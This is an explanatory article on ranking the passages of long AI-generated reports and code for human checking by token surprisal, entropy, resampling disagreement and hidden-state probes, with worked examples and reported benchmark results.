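# Using a language model's surprisal to choose which parts of long AI outputs people check first

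## What is surprisal, and why use it to choose what people check?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write text much faster than people can check it. One request can produce a forty-page report with several hundred factual claims, or a few thousand lines of code. Most of it may be fine, but it may also contain a wrong date or a reversed comparison, and a reviewer with one afternoon has to decide which parts to read closely.

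The faults can be as small as one symbol. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) gives the example of a short function that GPT-4o wrote to rotate the digits of a number. The function was wrong, and the repair involved only a ">=" on the third line. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where the volume of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold in about a year while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

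As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of the word that did come next, so unlikely words have high surprisal. When reading time is limited, one proposal is to use these probabilities, which the model computes anyway, to sort the passages by surprisal and read the highest first. If errors tend to occur in unlikely text, this should find more errors per hour than starting at page one.

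### Four numbers for each token

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Readers normally see only the tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs*, a guide for programmers, shows how to request the most likely tokens at each position and their log probabilities. Some vendors block access to these figures, as Gros and Devanbu note.

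Esmaeili (2026), in *TokenScope*, describes a tool for inspecting models that write code, and defines the usual measures. Write p(v) for the probability that the model gives to a candidate token v, and y for the token that the model actually produced. Then:

- generation probability = p(y)
- surprisal = −log₂ p(y)
- entropy = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over all candidates v
- margin = p(likeliest candidate) − p(second likeliest candidate)

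Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, a token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidate tokens before one is drawn. Four equally likely candidates give an entropy of 2 bits, and one nearly certain candidate gives an entropy close to 0.

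Suppose someone asks when the Suez Canal opened and the model answers, "It opened in 1867." The right year is 1869. The probabilities below are invented, and each position has only a few candidates so that the sums are easy to redo by hand. Each word or year counts as one token.

| Token | Candidates and their probabilities | Generation probability | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
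| It | It 0.90, The 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| opened | opened 0.25, was 0.25, officially 0.25, first 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| in | in 0.95, on 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| 1867 | 1869 0.50, 1867 0.25, 1868 0.125, 1859 0.125 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

For the date, the surprisal is −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, and the margin is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

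Surprisal depends on which option was chosen at a position, but entropy doesn't. If the model had drawn 1869, the entropy would still be 1.75 bits, but the surprisal would drop to 1 bit. The two can differ more when a second model scores the text. (The scoring model is the one whose probabilities are used to score a text, whether or not it wrote the text.) Suppose the scoring model gives 1869 a probability of 98%, and 1867 and 1868 1% each. Its entropy at that position is only 0.16 bits, but the surprisal of the written "1867" is 6.6 bits. A date that contradicts such a confident prediction seems like a better candidate for checking than anything in the table.

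### Unlikely is not the same as wrong

The last row of the table shows why the method might work. Training raises the probability of the tokens that follow in real text, so a model should give nearly all the probability to a date that thousands of documents repeat, but spread it over several years when few documents mention the date. A reviewer who sees 2 bits of surprisal on "1867" and almost none on "in" can reasonably check the date first.

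In the row for "opened", all four candidates lead to an acceptable sentence ("It was opened", "It officially opened" and so on), and the model has split its probability among them. Yet "opened" has the same surprisal as the wrong date, a higher entropy and a smaller margin, so it looks at least as suspect as the error by every measure in the table.

Real output has the same ambiguity. *LLMbench* (2026), an interface for closely comparing models' answers, reports one position in a response from Google's Gemini where the chosen token had a probability of 11.76% and the entropy was 2.315 bits, about the same uncertainty as five equally likely options. A reader can't tell from those two figures whether the options were different facts or different phrasings. The interface leaves tokens above roughly 70% unmarked and shades the rest from pale yellow to deep red, so it would give "opened" and "1867"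 the same colour.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that the most frequent low-probability tokens in models' written reasoning included both interchangeable openers, such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", and words that express doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood". *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) found a less encouraging pattern in mathematical solutions. The low-probability tokens were mostly replaceable content words, such as "particular" and "location", while the high-probability ones were operators, brackets and variable names, where one error can ruin the whole solution.

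That second result is a little less damaging than it sounds, because it ranks frequent tokens by their average probability. A minus sign that is usually near-certain may still be improbable on the one occasion when it is wrong. The tally does show that a reviewer who reads down a raw list of unlikely tokens will find many ordinary words. Sorting by surprisal can also fail in the opposite way, by missing an error the model is confident in. If training had led the model to give 1867 a probability of 98%, its surprisal would be 0.03 bits, too low for the sorting to bring it to anyone's attention.

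### Calibration and ranking

People want two different things from an error score, and a score can supply one without the other.

The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In Gros and Devanbu's weather example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. Reviewers check an output in spans, which can be phrases, claims, lines of code or proof steps. If the scores are calibrated, 80% of the spans scored 80% likely to be correct are correct. A probability can be calibrated for one question and not for another. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (2024) found that Codex, OpenAI's early code model, was well calibrated on whether its next token matched the real code, but cautioned that the same probabilities may work less well for judging whether a whole line is right or a program passes its tests. Reviewers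 need to know whether a span is correct, which token probabilities don't directly measure.

The second is ranking. A reviewer who has time to check only twenty spans needs the wrong ones near the top of the list, and their exact scores hardly matter. The following table lists five claims, one of which is wrong, with two invented scores for each. Both scores are estimates of the probability that the claim is wrong.

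| Claim | Wrong? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | no | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | yes | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 4 | no | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | no | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Brier skill score | | −1.19 | 0 |

Score A is badly calibrated because on average it gives a claim a 70% chance of being wrong, when only one in five is. But it ranks the incorrect claim first, so a reviewer with time for only one check would find the error. Score B is perfectly calibrated, since one claim in five is wrong, but it doesn't help the reviewer choose which claim to check.

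AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong span gets a more suspect score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a wrong span and 0 for a right one. Lower is better, but rare errors make low scores cheap, because a lazy score that always states the base rate b already achieves b(1 − b). The Brier skill score therefore measures improvement over that lazy score:

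Brier skill score = (B_ref − B) / B_ref, where B_ref = b(1 − b)

In the table, B_ref is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Score A has a Brier score of 0.35, so its skill is −1.19, while Score B's skill is exactly 0. Even small skill values can be useful. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) reports that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the journalism site 538 scored about 0.13 on World Cup matches. Another common measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the observed frequency. Gros and Devanbu warn that this error can be zero for a score like B.

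A's defect matters less than B's when choosing what to read. Given some checked examples, a standard rescaling can calibrate A's numbers without changing their order, but no rescaling can make B rank the spans. Calibration matters instead for deciding how many spans to check and when the rest are safe enough to leave unchecked.

Because errors are rare, a score with a good AUROC can still lead to a lot of wasted reading. In a report with 200 claims, 10 of them wrong, a score might flag 8 of the wrong claims and a tenth of the sound ones. Reviewers would then have 27 claims to check, 19 of them sound. Precision, the share of flagged spans that are wrong, is 8 out of 27, or 30%. Recall, the share of all errors that are flagged, is 80%. If reviewers have time to check only 27 claims, that is their review budget, and 80% is also the recall at budget, the share of all errors that lie in the spans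 they can check. Checking 27 claims at random would catch 13.5% of the errors on average, or between one and two.

Recall at budget comes closest to what a reviewer cares about, but many studies report other measures. For instance, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses a top-K hit rate, which counts a program as a success if at least one faulty line is among the K most suspect lines. The two measures agree when a program has only one faulty line, but when it has six, finding one of them still counts as a full success under the hit rate.

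### Where the idea came from

Speech recognition researchers have long marked doubtful words for people, a practice that *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) traces to work from 1997. Vertanen and Kristensson underlined dictated words in red, with a deeper shade for lower confidence (*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition*, 2008). *Confides* (Ha, Lim and colleagues, 2024) varied the opacity of the underline instead.

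Handwriting researchers added a budget, a limit on how much a person checks. *Interactive Handwriting Recognition with Limited User Effort* (Serrano, Giménez and colleagues, 2014) assumes that nobody will check a whole manuscript. The system asked a person about only the words with the lowest confidence, and it darkened the rest of the page image so that the person could correct "entonces" to "teutonico" without reading the line around it. In the team's earlier tests, a simulated user checked a fixed percentage of words, starting with the lowest confidence, and the researchers measured the error that remained. This measure is nearly the same as recall at budget. According to *Transcription*, the manual page for their software GiDoc, unreliable words appear in red and moderately reliable ones in orange.

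Uncertainty is only modestly good at identifying transcription errors, even though transcription should be the easy case. There is one right word, the one on the recording or the page, so uncertainty about the word is uncertainty about its correctness. Kuhn and colleagues tested nine current speech recognisers and found AUROC values from 0.68 to 0.87. Even when they picked the best threshold for each transcript with hindsight, which a real user couldn't do, only about half of the flagged words were errors, and about half of the errors went unflagged.

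Several wordings of a translation can be right, and early methods for estimating confidence in each word allowed for that. In *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Ueffing and Ney (2007) scored a word by adding up the probabilities of all the likely translations that contained it. They credit Gandrabur and Foster (2003) with the first work on the problem. A word that appeared in most of the likely translations scored well even if the rest of the sentence varied. Surprisal doesn't allow for other wordings in this way, because it is calculated from the one output the model produced. Comparing repeated samples partly makes up for this.

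Bach, Huang and Al-Onaizan (2011), in *Goodness*, displayed likely translation errors in large red type. Their predictor could not mark omissions, because a missing word leaves nothing to colour, and omissions made up 28% of the errors that human correctors fixed in their Arabic–English output. Vertanen and Kristensson had avoided this problem by drawing an empty gap wherever the recogniser gave some probability to a dropped word. Surprisal has no direct equivalent of that gap, because when a report leaves out a crucial exception, there is no token to score where the exception should be.

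*QE4PE* (2025) gave professional post-editors highlights based on the translation model's own log probabilities, as well as highlights from a trained error detector. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 measures over 12 translation directions and concluded that signals from inside the model have untapped potential. It also found that evaluations relying on a single annotator are unreliable, because people disagree about which words are errors.

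Colouring tokens by a language model's predictions began as a way to help people spot machine-written text. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) coloured a word green if it was among the model's ten most likely candidates, yellow for the top hundred, red for the top thousand and purple beyond that. Every token of "It opened in 1867" would be green. Human-written text contained words outside GPT-2's top hundred about 2.4 times as often as generated text did, and it contained improbable words even where the model concentrated its predictions on a few words. Purple words don't make a newspaper article less accurate, which is a reason for care when a model scores text written by a person or another model.

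By 2023 the display had become a teaching aid. In *A token-wise likelihood visualizer for GPT-2*, Willison recommended Linus Lee's visualiser, which colours each word by how unlikely it is under GPT-2. *onPanda* (2026) uses the same kind of colouring in a tool for people who correct model output for a living. The tool shows a probability colour under each token and offers up to twenty alternatives by default. When the annotator picks one, the tool deletes everything after that point and the model continues from the correction.

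## How do probabilities and disagreement become a ranked list of passages?

When tokens are coloured by probability or disagreement, the reviewer still has to work out which colours matter. To turn these numbers into a ranked list, software cuts the output into spans, scores each span, sorts the spans by score, and shows the reviewer as many as they have time to check.

*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this pipeline for biographies. GPT-4 split each biography into single-fact claims. The software matched the words of each claim back to the original text, because the token probabilities belong to that text and the claims sometimes rephrase it. It then combined the token scores within each claim and highlighted claims whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold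 set using separate examples.

About 5% of the claims from Vicuna 13b didn't match the text, and the researchers left them out. A review tool should show the reviewer which claims have no score instead of silently dropping them. When a word belonged to two claims and only one was suspect, the display left the word unmarked. If a reviewer can check only twenty claims, the tool can show the twenty most suspect instead of every claim past a threshold.

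### Cutting the text into spans

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty measures, describes a single token as too small to carry a meaning and a whole output as often too coarse for judging correctness. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901." Curie won her physics prize in 1903. Token scores for "was" and "a" are useless to a fact-checker, and "physicist" gets a moderate score only because other words could have followed "Polish". The sentence as a whole scores 0.52, which doesn't show where the error is. Scoring three spans separately locates it, with 0.08 for "Polish physicist", 0.12 for "the Nobel Prize" and 0.81 for "1901".

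Scores that pool token surprisal can also be highest on correct claims, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because specific facts can contain improbable words. "Born in 1879 in Ulm" is true of Albert Einstein, but a date and a small city are unlikely in most contexts.

Sentences are the easiest spans to split text into, and people already read in sentences, but one sentence often contains several claims. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of splitting text by checking the resulting spans against claims marked by another language model, counting a 30% overlap as a match. Splitting by sentence found 48% of the claims, and 85% of the sentences matched a claim. Sliding ten-token windows found 93% of the claims, but well over half of the windows matched none. A detector trained for the task found 97% of the claims, and 86% of its spans matched a claim. The same kind of scorer reached an AUROC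 of 0.86 on sentences and 0.93 on the detector's spans, so sentences are a tolerable choice when no trained detector is available. Code is already divided into lines, and proofs into steps.

### Combining the token scores

A span of twelve tokens has twelve surprisals, which must be reduced to one number before spans can be sorted. The example below uses the sentence "The canal opened in 1867 and cut the voyage from London to Bombay by thousands of miles." The first claim has the wrong year, and the second is right. The surprisals are invented, and each word counts as one token.

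| Claim | Surprisal of each word, in bits |
|---|---|
| The canal opened in 1867 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 3 |
| and cut the voyage from London to Bombay by thousands of miles | 1, 2, 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 0 |

Four common rules give different rankings:

| Rule | First claim (wrong) | Second claim (right) | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 4 / 5 = 0.80 | 11 / 12 = 0.92 | the right claim |
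| Minimum probability | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/4 (2 bits) | the wrong claim |
| Product of probabilities | 1/16 (4 bits) | 1/2,048 (11 bits) | the right claim |
| Highest mean in a three-word window | – | – | "1867 and cut" (2 bits) |

The mean obscures the doubtful year by averaging it with four predictable words. The minimum identifies the year because it scores each claim by its least likely token. The product penalises length, since every uncertain word lowers it further. The sliding window moves along the sentence three words at a time, regardless of where claims begin and end. It picks out the year in a fragment that straddles two claims, so the tool would have to widen the fragment before showing it to anyone. Lowest Span Confidence, a recent score for long answers, is also based on the least confident stretch of text.

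The minimum also has a weakness, because one unusual verb can move any sentence to the top of the list. Suppose the model had given "cut" a probability of 1/16 because "shortened" and "reduced" would have served equally well. The second claim's minimum probability would then be 1/16, or 4 bits of surprisal, and the claim would move to the top even though it is correct.

In experiments, the product does better than the example suggests. Fadeeva and colleagues found that it worked slightly better than the minimum and the average for their own token score, although the maximum over the claim worked best for plain entropy. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean, maximum, geometric mean and product on 16 models and four languages, and the product worked best for every method tested. Penalizing length may be partly justified, because a longer claim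 has more places to be wrong. The choice of rule also matters less once the token scores no longer reflect wording, since ordinary words then add almost nothing to the total.

Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, and no ranking rule can undo that. If the date "1867" appears on page 2, the model will usually give it a high probability when it comes up again on page 30. The ranking will therefore tend to flag only the first mention, and a reviewer who corrects it has to search for the others.

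### Separating doubt about facts from doubt about wording

Fadeeva and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model may spread its probability over several words. The words may introduce different kinds of fact, for example the year someone graduated or the subject they studied. They may express the same fact, such as "art" and "painting". Or they may express conflicting facts, such as "painting", "acting" and "sculpture". Only conflicting facts suggest an error, so Fadeeva and colleagues use a score, claim-conditioned probability, that removes the other two kinds of uncertainty.

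The method takes the ten likeliest candidates at each position and substitutes each one for the word that the model wrote. A small classifier then compares each new version with the original. It decides whether the new version entails the original, contradicts it or is neutral, meaning that it does neither. Candidates that entail the original count as the same claim in other words. Candidates that contradict it count as rival facts, and neutral ones drop out because they would have started a different claim. The score for a word is

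CCP(word) = (total probability of candidates that entail) / (total probability of candidates that entail or contradict)

and the uncertainty of a claim is

1 − CCP(word 1) × CCP(word 2) × …

with function words such as "in" and "the" set to 1.

In the Suez example from the start, "It opened in 1867", the words "opened" and "1867" both had a probability of 0.25. The alternatives to "opened" were "was", "officially" and "first". None of these supports or contradicts "It opened", so all three drop out of the denominator and the score for "opened" is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. The alternatives to "1867" were other years, which all contradict it, so its score stays at 0.25 / 1 = 0.25. The uncertainty of the claim is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

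Suppose the model had instead written "It opened in 1869" and given that year a probability of 0.98. Multiplying the raw probabilities gives an uncertainty of 0.79 for this sentence and 0.95 for the wrong one, so both look doubtful. Claim-conditioned probability gives 0.02 and 0.75, so only the wrong sentence looks doubtful.

Real gains were smaller. Fadeeva and colleagues asked language models for biographies of 100 famous people and labelled the English claims with FactScore, a tool that checks claims against Wikipedia. Their method had an AUROC of 0.66 for Mistral 7b, 0.66 for Vicuna 13b, 0.71 for Jais 13b and 0.58 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Multiplying raw probabilities gave 0.59, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.54 respectively. On 100 Vicuna claims that people had checked by hand, their method reached 0.78, against 0.67 for raw probability and 0.72 for FactScore. It beat FactScore even though FactScore can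 look things up, but 100 claims is a small sample. On claims that people checked in other languages, the method scored between 0.56, for GPT-4 in Arabic, and 0.68, for the Russian model Vikhr.

The method did worst on the two OpenAI models, perhaps partly because OpenAI's interface returned only five candidates per position. In a separate test, though, going from ten candidates to five lowered AUROC by only 0.02. The researchers also note that GPT-4 made few errors in the Arabic biographies. Every method ranked claims from the first few sentences better than claims from the whole biography.

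Dentan and colleagues retested the method on newer models, using 9,359 claims from hand-labelled answers. It still had the best AUROC of the methods that use token probabilities, but running its classifier added 46% to the generation time on a graphics processor, compared with 8% in the original paper. Their alternative, Kernel Token Contradiction, replaces the classifier with word statistics from Wikipedia. It treats two tokens as contradictory if they often appear beside the same neighbours, because such tokens can replace each other in a sentence. The score is high when a model that has written "$1," divides its probability between "699" and "499", and low when a model divides its probability between "an" and "the". Kernel Token Contradiction adds 5.6% to the generation time and needs no graphics processor.

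The newer method is also better at the top of the list, the part a reviewer with little time will read. In the section of the ranking that contains the first fifth of the errors, an average of 78% of the flagged claims were wrong, compared with 69% for claim-conditioned probability. Dentan and colleagues chose their best settings on the same claims, which inflates the 78% figure somewhat, but the settings also worked well on a second set of claims that were labelled automatically.

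Better handling of wording removes false alarms, but neither method can reveal an error for which the model offers no alternative.

### Disagreement between samples

Another way to look for rival facts is to run the same prompt several times and see whether the answer changes. If a model answers "1869" five times, "1867" three times and "1868" twice, the date is worth checking even if no single answer had unusual surprisal.

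Comparing answers word by word would exaggerate the disagreement, because a model rarely phrases a sentence the same way twice. Semantic entropy therefore compares meanings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* describes the method (*Semantic Entropy Probes*, 2024) in three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of error detectors, uses the simplest formula, in which the probability of a group is its share of the samples:

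H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ = (answers in group k) / (all answers)

For the ten answers above, the groups have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 ≈ 1.49 bits. Without grouping, ten differently worded answers would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples, even if they all agreed on the year.

The two-way test can be too strict because it can treat extra detail as disagreement. "It opened in November 1869" entails "It opened in 1869", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the test, applied literally, puts the two answers in separate groups.

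Semantic entropy doesn't need token probabilities. Some versions weight each answer by its probability, but the implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026) weights answers equally when probabilities are missing. *ShED-HD* (2025) notes that the count-based version works with services that return only text.

Measuring disagreement requires generating extra samples. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives five or ten as typical. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) says that generating ten, as the best-known study of semantic entropy did, takes a prohibitive amount of computation in many practical cases. Its statistical estimator reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, which would still mean about six instead of ten.

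Resampling is harder to use on long outputs. Ten versions of a forty-page report will differ in structure and emphasis, and one entropy for the whole report can't rank the passages inside it. Fadeeva and colleagues avoided resampling partly for this reason. The usual solution is to keep the claims of the original report fixed and ask a judge model whether each new version supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. For a report with 200 claims and ten new versions, this requires generating ten more forty-page reports and making 2,000 comparisons. Another variant takes less compute. It turns each claim into a question, such as "When did the Suez Canal open?", and samples only short answers, but it loses some of the context in which the model made the claim.

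A claim is hard to score when none of the other samples mention it. When Zhang and colleagues compared claims with 20 further samples, about 6% of the claims appeared in none of them. They discarded those claims, which is reasonable for a dataset, but a reviewer might need to see an invented detail that appears in only one version of a report. A tool could list such claims separately.

Resampling misses any mistake that the model makes every time. Asking different models can catch some of these, because a false date that one model repeats in all ten samples may not appear in another model's answer. Each extra model requires at least one generation, plus the comparisons. A weaker model will also contradict correct claims, which sends the reviewer to check sound passages. Several models may also share an error learned from similar text.

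### Scoring the text with a second model

A second model can also score a finished report without writing anything. The software feeds the report to the model and records the probability the model assigns to each token. This takes one pass over the text, which usually requires much less compute than generating a new report, and it works on text from any source.

When a model scores its own output, high surprisal shows that other words were likely at that point, but when another model does the scoring, it shows only that the text departs from that model's predictions. This can happen for reasons unrelated to errors. The two models may differ in style, or the scoring model may have been trained on too little text about an obscure subject to predict correct facts about it. It may also lack the material that the writing model worked from. If a report summarises a company's sales figures and the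 scoring model hasn't received the spreadsheet, it will assign high surprisal to the figures whether or not they are right. Giving the scoring model the original prompt and documents removes this last problem.

Fadeeva and colleagues objected to experiments that score one model's text with another model. Earlier researchers had labelled errors in text from GPT-3 and then measured a different "proxy" model's uncertainty on that text. They argued that the text differs too much from what the proxy would have produced, which biases the results. Such results are fair evidence about scoring with a second model, but poor evidence about how well a model's own probabilities reveal its errors.

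Scoring a text with a different model from the one that wrote it can reveal errors that the writing model's own probabilities would miss. Suppose the text says "1867" where the correct year is 1869, and the writing model gave "1867" a high probability. A scoring model that gives 1869 a high probability will still flag the error, but if it also gives "1867" a high probability, the error will go unflagged.

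Models divide text into tokens differently. One may treat "1867" as a single token and another as two, so their token scores can't be compared one to one. Tools that compare two models should first add up each model's surprisals over whole words or spans.

### Which services return token probabilities

By late 2026 the leading commercial services had mostly stopped returning these numbers, at least for their strongest models.

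OpenAI's guide to its GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, *Using GPT-6*, tells programmers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but a reviewer who wants their probabilities has to turn off the reasoning they would otherwise do before answering. That may well add more errors than the ranking finds.

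An API that lets users request log probabilities may not return all of them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers tested several GPT-5 models with reasoning off. The models returned the log probability of the token they had written, but requests for two or more candidates often ended in a server error. Surprisal can still be calculated from the written token alone, but entropy, margin and claim-conditioned probability all need the alternatives.

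In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that log probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them and described this as intended. Programmers can call Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface, but the log probability field is always empty, according to the Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.

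If the writing model returns only text, a reviewer can still use methods that need only text, such as resampling, which works with any service but requires extra generations. An open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, can score the finished report and provide the probability of every candidate token at every position. When the work allows it, using an open-weight model to write the report makes all the scores in this area available.

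Zhang and colleagues asked five open-weight models to rate their confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. The ratings were little better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60.

### Probes on hidden states

For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations, and derives its probabilities from them. A probe is a small network that learns to predict errors or uncertainty from these numbers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* used probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer instead of multiple samples, and other researchers have trained probes for code.

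SpanUQ, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, predicts the uncertainty of each span from the language model's hidden states. It has about 25 million parameters, under 0.2% of the size of Qwen3-14B, the largest dense model it was tried on. It averages the hidden states from three layers a little past the middle of the model, where a preliminary search found the strongest signal. It then proposes up to 32 spans, which may overlap, and predicts where each one starts and ends, whether it is a real claim and how uncertain it is. A second round refines these estimates. The process needs one pass through the language model and adds less than 3% to the response time, whereas resampling takes ten to twenty times as much computation as the original answer.

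The training labels came from resampling. For each of 20,000 prompts, the language model wrote one main answer and 20 further samples. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answer into claims and judged whether each sample supported, contradicted or didn't mention each claim. The label was

u = contradictions / (contradictions + supports)

If 12 samples support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 don't mention it, the label is 4 / 16 = 0.25. The label measures agreement between samples, and nobody checked the claim against a source, so a false claim that all the samples repeat gets a label of 0.

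Across five language models, the probe's AUROC was 0.908 to 0.944, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for average token entropy. These figures measure how well each method predicts whether at least half of the samples that address a claim contradict it, not how well it finds false claims.

Zhang and colleagues asked five independent annotators to judge 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B, with an outside reference for every judgment. The annotators found 18.6% of the spans wrong. The researchers then removed the fifth of the spans that each method ranked most suspect and reported the error rate among the rest. The table converts those rates into recall at budget for a reviewer who can check 20% of the spans.

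| Method | Error rate in the unchecked 80% | Share of all errors found | Share of checked spans that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 10.5% | 55% | 51% |
| Token entropy | 15.2% | 35% | 32% |
| SelfCheckGPT (ten samples) | 16.1% | 31% | 29% |
| Stated confidence | 16.4% | 29% | 27% |
| Random choice | 18.6% | 20% | 19% |

People who read only the fifth of the text that SpanUQ ranks highest find more than half of the errors. That is useful, but much less impressive than one would expect from an AUROC of 0.94. Token entropy, which needs no training, still finds nearly twice as many errors as random choice. The table is unfair to resampling because the researchers gave SelfCheckGPT one score per answer and applied it to every span in that answer. Their own labels, a form of resampling at the level of claims, did better than the probe: the 15% of spans with labels of 0.5 or more contained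 61% of the errors. The probe approximates the result of drawing 20 extra samples with less computation, but loses some accuracy.

It also misses the kind of error they miss. Appendix C.4 of the paper reports that 8.6% of the 1,709 spans with labels below 0.5 were wrong, which is about 147 of the 373 errors, or 39%. Zhang and colleagues describe these errors as confident hallucinations, in which the model makes the same false claim in every sample.

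Their breakdown suggests that this description fits only some of the 147 errors. Among spans with labels under 0.2, where nearly all the samples agreed, 5.8% were wrong, or about 91 errors. The other 56 or so had labels between 0.2 and 0.5, so a substantial minority of the samples contradicted them, and a reviewer who went further down the list would reach them fairly soon. The 91, about a quarter of all the errors, are harder to find because they are scattered among more than 1,500 spans that look safe.

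Training rewards the probe for giving a claim a low score when the samples show no doubt about it. This works against the researchers' hope that hidden states may reveal doubt that the samples don't show, although that is still possible in principle. A probe trained on checked facts would not have this particular problem, but someone would have to check the facts.

Errors in the opposite direction are less serious. Of the 291 spans with labels of 0.5 or more, 22.3% were correct. The researchers examined 45 of these, and in 40 the samples did contradict each other, so the model was unreliable on the point even though its main answer happened to be right. Checking such a claim takes a reviewer some time but does no other harm.

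Probes need access to hidden states, which rules out commercial services that return only text. Each language model also needs its own probe. For one model, generating the samples took about 40 hours of GPU time, judging them cost about $1,000, and training took up to nine more hours. A score of 0.9 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.9 from another, so a team that reviews output from several models should rank each model's spans separately, or check a sample from each and calibrate the scores before merging the lists.

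## Do the scores find factual errors in long reports?

Most tests of uncertainty scores measure how well the scores predict whether a whole answer contains an error. This is useful for choosing which of a thousand short answers to read, but less useful for a forty-page report, which probably contains errors and whose reviewer needs to know where they are. Fewer tests measure how well scores locate the wrong words, and simple scores do worse on those tests.

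### Lowest Span Confidence

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, propose a score for whole answers that also points to a place in the text. They wanted a compromise between the mean, which hides a short error in a long answer, and the minimum, which reacts to any odd token. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the probabilities of the tokens within each word.
2. Average each word's result with that of the next word.
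3. Find the pair of words with the lowest average. The answer's risk is the negative natural logarithm of that average.

In the Suez sentence, "It opened in 1867", the words had probabilities of 0.90, 0.25, 0.95 and 0.25. The three pairs of adjacent words average 0.575, 0.60 and 0.60, so the score picks the lowest pair, "It opened", and narrowly misses the wrong year.

Averaging the probabilities of neighbouring words also limits how much one unlikely word can raise the risk. If the words on both sides of a wrong year have probabilities close to 1, the pair's average can't fall below about 0.5, however unlikely the year is, and the risk can't rise above 0.69. Qiao and colleagues describe one answer with a risk of 0.69, and about 99% of comparable answers scored higher. The method therefore works best when several unlikely words are next to each other, but a wrong date or figure is often a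 single word.

The researchers tested the score on seven benchmarks. Five consist of questions with short answers, and the other two have longer texts. RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and descriptions written from source material, and FELM contains open-ended answers in five domains. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing answers with errors from answers without them.

| Benchmark | Mean surprisal | Minimum probability | Lowest Span Confidence |
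|---|---|---|---|
| Four short-answer benchmarks, four model families | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions), three families | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| RAGTruth, two sizes of Llama 2 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| FELM, three families | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

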